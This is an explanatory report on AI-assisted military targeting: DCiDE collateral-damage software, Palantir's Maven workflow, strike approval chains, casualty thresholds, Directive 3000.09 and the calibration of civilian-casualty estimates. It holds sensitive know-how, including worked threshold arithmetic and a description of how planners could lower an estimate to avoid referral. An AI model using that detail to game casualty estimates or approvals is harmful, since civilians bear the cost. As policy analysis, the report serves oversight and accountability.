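DCiDE uses quick approximations of slower, more detailed models, so DOT&E stresses the need to minimize uncertainty in the detailed ones. In 2023 the programme's engineers tested bombs that burst underground or beneath buildings, and measured the debris. The Joint Chiefs had acknowledged a gap in knowledge about debris in their 2015 instruction. The engineers also updated the tables of collateral effects radii to reduce their margins of error. This work should improve predictions of a bomb's physical effects,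 but it provides no information about who is in the area.

Neither CENTCOM nor DOT&E describes how DCiDE lays out its results. The August 2026 course materials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the software and its imagery alongside separate worksheets for casualties and aimpoints, so it is unclear how much of the casualty calculation the program performs. When Defense Daily asked whether the program reduces civilian casualties, the Pentagon had released no information on the question. Larry Lewis, who has co-written two studies linked to the US Joint Staff on civilian casualties, answered the same question with "we don't really have an answer".

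### Maven Smart System, screen by screen

Maven Smart System covers far more of the targeting process. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone video with AI, and its main contractor is the US software company Palantir. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Pentagon official said US forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets during the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026, Breaking Defense reported.

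The sequence below combines several demonstrations and documents. Military customers can configure the software, so a particular unit's screens may differ.

The user starts with a map and live images from satellites or drones. Image-recognition models find objects that may be targets, and the software puts a labeled yellow box around each one. Analysts confirm or correct the labels. In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, narrowed a list of potential targets to one car in a parking lot. He summed up the next step as "left click, right click, left click", according to *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military wage* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Business Insider article.

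At a 2025 exhibition, Palantir engineers demonstrated a "collateral concern check", which searches lists of protected places for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites within a set distance of the proposed target. The search always includes the no-strike list, but users choose the other lists, the distance and the number of checks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, the engineers proposed adding phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid groups. An optional AI tool searches such material for civilians, including people who are present only briefly, and the user confirms or rejects each finding.

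The search distance can differ from the weapon's reach. If a user searches within 100 metres and then picks a bomb with a hazard area of 150 metres, the check will miss a clinic 120 metres away. A search with no results means only that the chosen lists contain nothing within that distance. A family sheltering in an unlisted warehouse would not appear unless someone had recorded or detected them.

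Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure, describes an application in which staff nominate targets on a board with a column for each stage of targeting. Each target moves from column to column as staff investigate it and send it for approval. Staff can attach photographs and documents, specify which approvals a sensitive target needs, and see a log of changes. The board can also alert them that intelligence is getting old, which addresses one weakness of an estimate based on last week's observations. People see only the parts of the board their role permits. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The approver's screen may therefore differ from the analyst's, and the brochure does not specify what the approver must open or read before approving a target.

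Maven then proposes and ranks the aircraft, vehicles or other forces that could carry out the strike. CSIS reports that in public demonstrations the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel requirements. In Stanley's demonstration, the software identified a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle as the "best asset". In *AI at war*, Pigman (2026) says this general process turns an observed threat into a set of options for a commander.

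After choosing an option, the user can order the strike in the same interface and watch the result through drones and other sensors. Palantir's brochure also describes ordering new satellite images to speed up damage assessment. It doesn't mention counting civilian casualties afterwards or comparing them with an earlier estimate.

### The missing civilian-harm estimate

No known public source shows an estimate of civilian harm on the screen where a Maven user compares strike options. The closest feature is the collateral concern check, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as a search for protected places and signs of civilians. The magazine does not mention an estimate of how many people a given weapon would kill or injure. CSIS writes that Maven puts information about civilian populations and friendly forces in the same interface, but CSIS does not list a casualty estimate among the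 quantities for comparing options.

The classified system may still have one. Palantir's brochure mentions "risk thresholds" without explaining them, and staff could attach a DCiDE graphic to a target's file. Christensen notes that the US method excludes many direct-fire weapons, so the machine gun in Stanley's demonstration is also a poor test. A demonstration with a 500-pound bomb in a town would be more informative.

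The layout matters even if the casualty estimate is available elsewhere. An approver who can sort three options by minutes but must open an attachment to compare expected casualties can choose the fastest strike more easily than the least harmful one. Experiments are needed to test whether the layout changes which option approvers choose.

### When approval completes the link

Rozouvan's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes (2026) describes a configuration in which a person approves a target and Palantir's software then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. A Palantir representative gave another example, in which the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing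 the missile.

The two arrangements leave different amounts of human control. The pilot in the Link 16 example can still refuse to fire, although it is unclear how much of the intelligence the pilot would see. If the first approval is the last human act, there would be no final check for new arrivals like the one the crew made in the invented strike on the radio office.

Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a person remains in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate targeting, within legal limits. Rozouvan relies on conversations with Palantir staff and a demonstration in London. This evidence supports the claim that the company can offer software set up this way, but it doesn't show how many forces use it in combat or which checks they require before approval.

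### What language models add

A large language model lets the user question the system in ordinary sentences. Maven's language tools run on another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished company documents, describes one tool for working with uploaded documents, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building new functions without writing code. A former Maven technology chief said the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

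In an early demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an operator monitoring eastern Europe gets an alert that enemy equipment is gathering near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot for details and for a guess at which units are involved. The operator then uses the chatbot to send a drone to look, get several options for attacking and arrange to jam the enemy's radios, Vice reported. According to CSIS, the video illustrated capabilities Palantir planned for the future. NDTV, drawing on Wired, later described a similar exchange in demonstrations of software that can run Anthropic's model Claude.

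Claude's part in actual operations appears narrower. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models arrived. The model behind the interface may change, because the US government ordered agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

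A model that recommends no targets can still affect what an approver believes. Suppose a field report reads "two families may have moved back into the flat, not confirmed". A summary could turn this into "flat possibly occupied", which drops the number of families, or leave it out because the report is unconfirmed. A list of proposed courses of action can likewise include three ways to strike but omit the option of waiting. The published demonstrations don't measure how often such omissions occur.

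### What a demonstration can establish

A vendor's demonstration is good evidence that a function exists, at least in a form that works in the demonstration, and it shows what the designers chose to show the user. It is much weaker evidence of performance, because the company picks the scenario, the data and the operator. The public demonstrations give no error rate for the yellow boxes and no count of protected places that a search missed. Palantir's brochure includes the disclaimer that "actual results and experiences may vary".

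The Pentagon's demonstration has a similar limitation. The presenter, Stanley, was a customer, but the talk was at Palantir's conference and Palantir posted the video. The main claim was that a process once spread over eight or nine systems now takes place in one and takes much less time. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it cites covers only speed and staffing.

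A company can't demonstrate how a military will use its product in combat. Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK and Europe head, told the BBC in an interview that MyJoyOnline republished that military customers are responsible for how it is used. Analysts quoted in the article worried that users would have little time for "meaningful verification" of the output. Finding out whether they have enough time would require records of what approvers opened, how long they looked at it and what they changed.

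### Four outputs that look alike

A targeting display can show four kinds of output. A detection score gives a model's confidence that an object is of a certain type, such as a truck. A weapon-effect prediction estimates what a weapon will do, such as its chance of destroying the truck or how far its fragments will travel. A civilian-harm estimate combines those predicted effects with information about the people and buildings nearby. A ranking orders options by criteria that someone has chosen. CSIS describes boxes, labels and ranked options in Maven, but doesn't report whether users see a numerical detection score.

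Suppose a drone films a vehicle behind the bakery, a week after the strike on the radio office. The software draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "military truck, 96%". A search of the no-strike list finds nothing within 100 metres, because the bakery is not on the list. The software offers the three options in the table below, ranked by time. All the figures are invented, and the last column does not appear on the screen.

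| Rank | Option | Time to strike | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft with a 500-pound bomb | 4 minutes | 95% | 7 |
| 2 | Drone with a small missile | 9 minutes | 85% | 1 |
| 3 | Armoured vehicle with a machine gun | 20 minutes | 70% | 0 |

An approver in a hurry sees 96%, 95%, first place and no protected sites, and chooses the bomb. None of these values accounts for the customers queuing for bread. If the detector is well calibrated, 96 in 100 such boxes contain a military truck, but this truck may be army surplus that the baker bought. The 95% is high partly because the bomb is large, and a larger bomb also endangers more people. The bomb ranks first only because the aircraft can strike soonest, and sorting by expected casualties would reverse the order.

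With the last column on the screen, the approver could see that waiting five more minutes lowers the expected casualties from seven to one, and could ask whether the truck is likely to stay that long. The approver could also mistake the zero in the third row for a sign that the strike is safe. The analyst reached zero by assuming that the man in the driver's seat was a fighter. If he is the baker, the machine gun will kill a civilian whom the analyst did not count.

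## Who approves a strike, and under what rules

An officer can approve dropping the 500-pound bomb on the truck behind the bakery only if someone more senior has delegated the power to approve that kind of strike. In US practice, this power passes from the president and the secretary of defense to the commander for a region, and then to the commander of the force doing the fighting, who may delegate part of it. Rules of engagement limit what each of them can approve. The US Joint Staff notes that these limits depend on the type of target and the collateral damage estimate. For example, a brigadier might be able to approve a strike on a rocket launcher in an empty field, but have to refer a strike on the same launcher beside a school to a superior.

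Many people usually work on a strike before it reaches the person who approves it. In the process that the US Joint Staff described in 2009, targeting cells at several headquarters worked on the estimate together and consulted intelligence agencies when necessary. Someone then briefed the commander, who approved or refused the strike. The commander depends on what the briefing includes. In March 2017, a US brigadier general in Erbil, Iraq, approved a strike on two snipers in Mosul that killed more than 100 civilians. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known how many people were in the building, Defense Daily reported.

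### The lawyer, the president and the coalition partner

The military lawyer on a targeting staff advises the commander, who makes the decision, but in practice the lawyer's objection can work much like a veto. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the Predator operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that a lawyer at US Central Command (CENTCOM) said the air commander could not shoot because nobody knew who the four people near Omar were. Gersten's team was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces lost track of him. This is only Gersten's account, and he still disagrees with the lawyer.

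Some strikes need approval from the president or the secretary of defense, through a process called Sensitive Target Approval and Review. According to the US Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the process normally covers targets that still have a "high" call after the level 5 casualty estimate, or that the president or secretary has designated because striking them would carry an unacceptable strategic risk. A target can also be sensitive because of the political consequences of striking it. An empty villa that belongs to a neighbouring country's ruler might have an estimate of zero casualties and still need the president's approval, and an impact preview would not show this.

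In a coalition, the country that supplies the aircraft may have to agree as well. In Afghanistan, US rules of engagement applied to US aircraft and other rules applied to everyone else's, so the choice of aircraft determined which rules a strike had to follow and which approvals it needed. Countries often place an officer, informally called a "red card holder", in the shared headquarters to refuse missions that would break their national rules. The Netherlands did this during the campaign in which its aircraft bombed Hawija, Iraq, in 2015. The veto covers only the country's own forces, so if one partner refuses to bomb the radio office, the coalition commander may still be able to send another partner's aircraft.

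### How a casualty threshold routes a strike

A casualty threshold, or non-combatant casualty cutoff value in US usage, is the casualty estimate above which a strike needs higher approval. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the strike commander had to ask the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the secretary of defense or the president for approval.

Suppose a brigadier can approve strikes with up to five expected casualties. A guest house beside the target has 2,000 square feet of floor space, and the population table gives three people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is 1.0. The analyst judges that 80% of the floor lies inside the hazard area:

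2,000 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000 × 3 × 1.0 = 4.8, which rounds up to 5

The call is "low", and the brigadier can approve the strike. A second analyst looks at the same image and puts the share at 85%:

2,000 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000 × 3 × 1.0 = 5.1, which rounds up to 6

The call is now "high", so a more senior commander has to approve the strike. Under the official method, analysts judge the affected share only to the nearest 5%, so the two analysts differ by the smallest possible step. Their unrounded casualty estimates differ by 0.3, and neither analyst can tell how many guests are staying that night.

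The threshold does not determine whether the strike is lawful, and the brigadier must still refuse one that would cause excessive harm. Staff may come to treat any strike under the threshold as allowed in advance, which is how press reports describe the use of thresholds in Gaza. A threshold also gives planners a reason to lower an estimate of six to five. They might choose a smaller bomb, which protects the guests, but they might instead assume a smaller hazard area for the same bomb. The approver would then see the same estimate of five even though the guests were no safer.

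Referring a strike to a senior commander does not necessarily lead to closer scrutiny. Gersten, who later became a deputy commander in the coalition against Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority to approve a strike with up to 15 expected civilian casualties. He told Defense Daily that Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the referral rarely stopped a strike once Gersten had asked. Having to ask may still have prevented some strikes, since officers are less likely to wake a general for a strike they have doubts about, but Gersten's count would not include those.

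### The end of the US threshold in 2018

The US military removed casualty thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", and the Pentagon described the change as a lesson from the campaign against Islamic State. Under the 2015 instruction, the meanings of "low" and "high" at level 5 depended on the threshold. The Pentagon has not published the later text, so it is unclear what the two terms mean now.

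Gersten traces the threshold to the failed attempt on Mullah Omar. Some months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on limits in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers and others who questioned their authority. If the limit was six and four civilians were present, the commander could go ahead. By this account, the threshold was first meant to give commanders permission to strike and was only later seen as protecting civilians. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016.

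Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued that a threshold forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that air power leaves the people ordering strikes far removed from those living below. He also said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds lead to less civilian harm. The article cites no data for this claim, and commanders who set a low threshold probably restrict strikes in other ways too, so the threshold's own effect would be hard to isolate.

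Opponents object to replacing judgment with a number. Gersten argued that commanders train throughout their careers to judge proportionality in fast and confusing conditions, which a fixed value cannot reflect. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that a threshold of zero goes far beyond what the law requires, prolongs the war and gives groups such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Deptula's objection is serious for a rule that forbids strikes or delays them for hours, but weaker for a threshold of five with a quick referral.

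Marc Garlasco, military adviser to the Dutch organization PAX and a former Pentagon targeting analyst, doubted the estimates. He recalled that planners in 2003 used old Iraqi census figures, and asked why anyone should model civilian deaths if they could not trust the result. But commanders rely on the same estimates when they use their own judgment. Removing the threshold ended an automatic referral without making the estimates more reliable. Woods said he would worry less about the change if the estimates were properly calibrated and commanders learned from their errors.

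### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US policy cited most often in debates about AI and human control. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

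The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying this ambiguity over from the original 2012 version. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US government told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and its surroundings. For example, a ship's defences may have seconds to react to incoming missiles, while planners may have weeks to study a building.

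A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The published text is less strict. It sets requirements for testing and senior review, and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that attack without any further human decision. When the Pentagon issued the current version in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorizing fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying them.

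On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks.

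In a widely reported contract dispute in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The June memorandum favored the Pentagon's position by requiring contract terms that prevent any company from blocking the use of a system the military depends on.

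### Why the directive may not cover targeting software

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets and recommends a bomb does not fire anything itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive therefore misses software that can determine much of the outcome before a commander sees the file. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to require that a named person be accountable for each engagement involving such software and that operators review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.

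Despite the exclusion, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the approver's duties apply to these strikes, however the target reached the list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, who wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war with Iran. But requiring a person to decide does not establish what that person must see first, or how the military should test the software used to prepare the decision. If the directive were extended to decision-support systems, it would also need to define clearly which ones it covers, because the term includes the program that draws collateral hazard areas and, in a loose sense, even a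 digital map.

Congress has considered a broader rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reported that the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgment. A rule about planning would cover targeting software as well as weapons, but the draft borrows its phrase about human judgment from the directive, and neither document defines it.

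The Pentagon also approved new joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the doctrine opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a company blog post based on Bloomberg's report, quotes a passage on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and interprets it to mean that commanders will supervise strikes instead of approving them. The quoted words don't establish that, because an "action" could be redirecting a drone's camera rather than firing a missile. The doctrine also reportedly warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

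### US civilian-harm policy since 2022

Garlasco argued that a wider system, civilian harm mitigation, had replaced the threshold. The system covers training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating strikes and compensating victims. The Pentagon adopted a detailed plan for such a system in August 2022, a year after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the plan's origins to the first Trump administration.

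*Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) reports that the plan contained more than a hundred actions and called for 166 new staff. Some would study the places where civilians live and work, so that planners would know more about a neighbourhood before choosing targets. Others would assess reports of harm after strikes. The plan also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop methods and training, and brought back a school that teaches staff to challenge a group's assumptions. These measures address who is within the predicted area of a weapon's effects and whether the target is the right one.

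The Pentagon did not issue the formal instruction on civilian harm until December 2023, more than a year late, which delayed every action that depended on it. By November 2024 the military had filled nearly all the posts, but it refused to let Hunke and colleagues see the updated doctrine, so they could not judge how thoroughly it had changed. The Joint Chiefs had also reissued their collateral damage instruction in July 2024.

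The policy has weakened since 2025. In March of that year, news organizations reported that the Pentagon planned to close both the new center and the office that oversaw civilian-harm policy. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the "gutting" of US civilian-harm mitigation and links it to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Just Security found that no Pentagon body appeared to be responsible for directing AI investment towards protecting civilians. Lawfare also blames the target-selection process and a lack of institutional commitment, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly.

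The written policy still exists. Wondrasek lists the 2023 instruction among the current rules in September 2026, and reports that the new targeting doctrine has material on reducing civilian harm. But an instruction has little effect if nobody has the job of carrying it out. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's new group for autonomous warfare had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. If the cuts were as deep as RUSI suggests, US forces have lost both the automatic referral and much of what Garlasco believed had replaced it.

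### NATO, British and Israeli rules

Allied policies are similarly general. A 2024 UK defence policy on AI requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles for AI call for clear human responsibility but do not specify which officer must approve an AI-supported strike or what that officer must check.

The Israeli military said in 2024 that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target identified by its software is lawful. This is more specific than the British and NATO wording because it gives a person a particular task. The directives are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence or time the check requires.

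### Four positions an approver can hold

Policy debates often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. For impact previews, it helps to divide the approver's role further by what the person decides and what happens if they do nothing.

| Position | If the person does nothing | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|
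| Choosing among options | No strike | How the listed weapons compare in speed, effect and expected harm |
| Confirming one option | No strike | Whether this target and this weapon are acceptable |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The strike goes ahead | Whether anything is visibly wrong before time runs out |
| Approving a class of targets in advance | Later strikes go ahead within the limits | Whether the description, area, period and weapons are acceptable |

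An approver who chooses among options can see the drawbacks of each. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which a target is about to move, so an analyst asks the software for options that use only forces already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, and the software updates the damage estimate. The commander can then weigh the risk of losing the target against the greater risk to civilians. But the choice is still limited to what the software lists. With the truck behind the bakery, the best option may be to wait until the customers have gone. If the list contains only weapons, the approver has to think of waiting unaided.

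If the software proposes only the 500-pound bomb, with seven expected casualties, the approver can still compare the label on the truck with the live video and ask whether seven casualties would be excessive. But the screen doesn't show that a small missile would lower the figure to one. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to consider less harmful weapons where feasible, so the approver would have to ask the staff what other weapons they considered.

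Under a veto rule, a strike goes ahead unless a person stops it, rather than waiting for approval. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the Pentagon defines operator-supervised weapons as those that can select and attack targets without further input but that a person can override. Suppose the approver has 30 seconds to stop a strike. That may be enough to notice an ambulance beside the targeted truck, but probably not to find out who owns the truck or when someone last updated the no-strike list. If six proposals arrive at once, the approver has an average of five seconds for each. A broken radio link would prevent a strike that needs confirmation, but not one that goes ahead unless vetoed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that time pressure and automation bias turn this kind of supervision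 into rubber-stamping.

With the same weapon, an operator may either decide whether to attack or only supervise. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, the operator has to make the final decision to attack. A military could drop that requirement by changing its procedures, without buying new drones.

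Human approval is furthest removed from the strike when it covers a class of targets. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not define how narrow the group must be. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

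The commander in that example could have checked the original sighting, the search area and the number of civilians expected there. An impact preview made then would describe tanks in an open field. If a tank has since moved beside a farmhouse, the drone may attack it without anyone having seen an estimate of the harm to people in the farmhouse.

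## Records comparing predicted and actual civilian harm

Only records of many strikes can show whether estimates of civilian harm are well calibrated. The US military has produced formal estimates for more than two decades, but no known public study compares them with the actual harm.

### Calls to check the method

In the 2010 *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, written for the Joint Staff, Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis called on the US military to validate its estimating tools and procedures with real-world data, Defense Daily reported. The study is not public. Lewis repeated the call with the law professor Ryan Goodman in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* (2018), writing that the formal estimate, "as rigorous as it is, has never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed studying how well estimates match results and whether some situations need a different model.

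Lewis and Goodman allowed that the method might overstate the harm from some strikes. If it does, correcting it would let commanders attack targets that they now avoid without good reason, so the military would gain from the study even if it cared only about destroying targets.

Lewis told Defense Daily in early 2021 that nobody had done the work because no office was pushing for it and it had no dedicated resources. Later that year, the New York Times reported that military officials admitted they had not analysed their casualty assessments in aggregate. In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a 2022 review by the research organization RAND, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues also found that the Pentagon was not organized to analyse trends in civilian casualties. Lewis co-wrote that review, so it does not independently confirm his view.

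The Joint Chiefs of Staff based technical updates to the 2015 method on lessons from five operations, including the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But engineers can correct a blast radius after inspecting bomb damage without comparing predicted casualties with actual casualties.

Since March 2019, a separate instruction has required commanders to assess collateral damage after a strike, a step that was previously optional. Analysts look for damage outside the target's boundary, including deaths and injuries, and compare it with the estimate made before the strike. In principle, each strike now provides data for checking how accurate the estimates are. According to McNerney and colleagues, however, staff assessing a strike generally focus on whether it achieved its military purpose, then move on to the next target.

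The Joint Chiefs reissued the method in July 2024, and no calibration study appears to have been published since, though a classified one may exist. An order to review the method periodically would not guarantee such a study, because reviewers can check procedures, tables and training without comparing any estimates with outcomes.

### What a calibration study needs

Researchers would first need the estimate as it stood when the commander approved the strike, and the assumptions behind it. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts are to put their assumptions in the electronic target folder. Strikes in self-defence may have no such folder.

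Many files would also contain no casualty estimate, because only level 5 produces one. For strikes cleared at levels 1 to 4, researchers could count how often civilians were killed or injured. A few casualties would not prove the method wrong, since a "low" rating still allows some risk.

The count after the strike must measure the same thing as the estimate, which includes injuries as well as deaths. The Pentagon counted 22 civilians killed and 13 injured in Iraq and Syria in 2019, and 108 killed and 75 injured in Afghanistan. Explosions usually injure more people than they kill, so these figures probably miss many of the injured. Ideally, the people counting would not know the estimate, because someone who expects two casualties may stop looking after finding two.

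The study also needs a rule for disputed deaths, and the rule can change the result. The Pentagon calls a report "credible" if it is more likely than not that US or coalition forces killed or injured civilians, which officials interpret as a probability of 51%. Suppose ten reports each describe five deaths, and each has a 40% chance of being true. Under the Pentagon's rule, officials would record no deaths, although the expected number is 20:

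10 × 5 × 0.40 = 20

If reports of 50 deaths each had a 60% chance of being true, officials would record all 50 deaths, although the expected number is 30. McNerney and colleagues found that in practice officials often required a probability higher than 51%, particularly for strikes on buildings. Officials tended to reject a report if military video showed no dead civilians, even when people under the rubble would not have been visible.

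McNerney and colleagues recommend using a range for civilian casualties. Wille reports in *Accounting for Civilian Victims in Iraq* that Australia acknowledged between 6 and 18 civilian casualties from a June 2017 strike in Mosul, Iraq. With a range, researchers can see which conclusions depend on the disputed count. For example, a pre-strike estimate of five would have been too low anywhere in that range, but an estimate of ten could have been too high or too low.

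### How far the counts differ

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths from US and coalition operations differ too much to show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The 2017 figures below come from *Why Does Counting Civilian Casualties Matter* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), and the 2019 figures come from McNerney and colleagues.

| Place and year | Official count of deaths | Independent counts of deaths |
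|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, 2017 | 793 | Well over double |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 | 490 to 1,118 |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 | 559 |

Suppose analysts had predicted 100 deaths from the 2019 strikes in Syria. That prediction would be almost five times too high compared with the official count and almost five times too low compared with the lowest independent count. Two researchers with the same estimates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the method by choosing different counts.

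The counts differ partly because the people who make them have different information. The military relies mainly on strike records, intelligence and images from above. Outside groups use local news, social media and sometimes interviews with survivors, but they can't see the military's strike records unless it releases them, so they may attribute a death to the wrong air force. The counts can also differ in scope. The Pentagon's report for 2025 (Department of War, 2026) includes only casualties attributed to US-operated weapons, while an independent total may cover a whole coalition.

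Lewis also studied the gap for CNA, a US research organization. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, reports that he attributed the low US figures for drone strikes to institutional culture and estimation techniques. Lewis and Goodman later wrote that US counts tend to be too low and that independent ones "can tend to be too high". The true number may therefore lie between them, though not necessarily halfway.

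The military is especially poor at detecting civilian casualties from the air. In Afghanistan in 2010, assessments based on air video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. A lack of bodies on video is therefore weak evidence that nobody died. The sample is small and includes only cases where someone found casualties, so it does not show how often strikes harm civilians.

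Civilian harm is hardest to assess when a strike hits a building. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis says that the military does not know who is inside before a strike and can't see the effect on them afterwards. A 2018 Joint Staff review examined 191 incidents in the campaign against Islamic State that the military had accepted as credible. Military sources had helped identify all but 23 of them, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources are good at detecting small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but often miss civilian harm from strikes on buildings, which tend to kill more people. A study that relied on military sources alone would therefore be least reliable for strikes on buildings,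 where the estimates matter most.

Troops on the ground can inspect a site and talk to witnesses, but the United States had few in the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria. A second RAND review from 2022 found that more ground forces could have improved the coalition's ability to reduce and respond to civilian harm there, according to the Washington Examiner article *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties in battle*. The review defined civilian harm to include displacement and damage to homes, hospitals and power supplies, which a study that counted only casualties would leave out. By the end of the battle, an estimated 60% to 80% of the city was uninhabitable.

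Some of the military's records are missing or hard to find. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and one official had to fly to another country to get a copy of a video database. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people had to reconstruct three days of fighting to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit one building. The unit that assessed civilian casualties in the campaign often had the most trouble finding video of strikes in self-defence. A study of only well-documented strikes would include too few of the hurried ones, whose estimates are probably the least accurate.

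Poor counts could also make future estimates worse. In Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon's Civilian Casualty Assessments*, Goodman argues that undercounting after strikes may distort commanders' expectations of harm from later ones, because the military tries to learn from past results. The distortion would be greater if the military calibrated its method of estimating harm against its own counts. If those counts missed half the casualties, an accurate method would appear to predict twice as many as occurred, and adjusting it to match the counts would make every later estimate half what it should be.

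Lewis described "a systematic problem" in which strikes on buildings caused civilian casualties that nobody had expected when approving the strikes. The known cases show that this happened repeatedly, but not how often it happened among all strikes on buildings or whether estimates for other strikes were too high.

### Why approved strikes can do more harm than predicted

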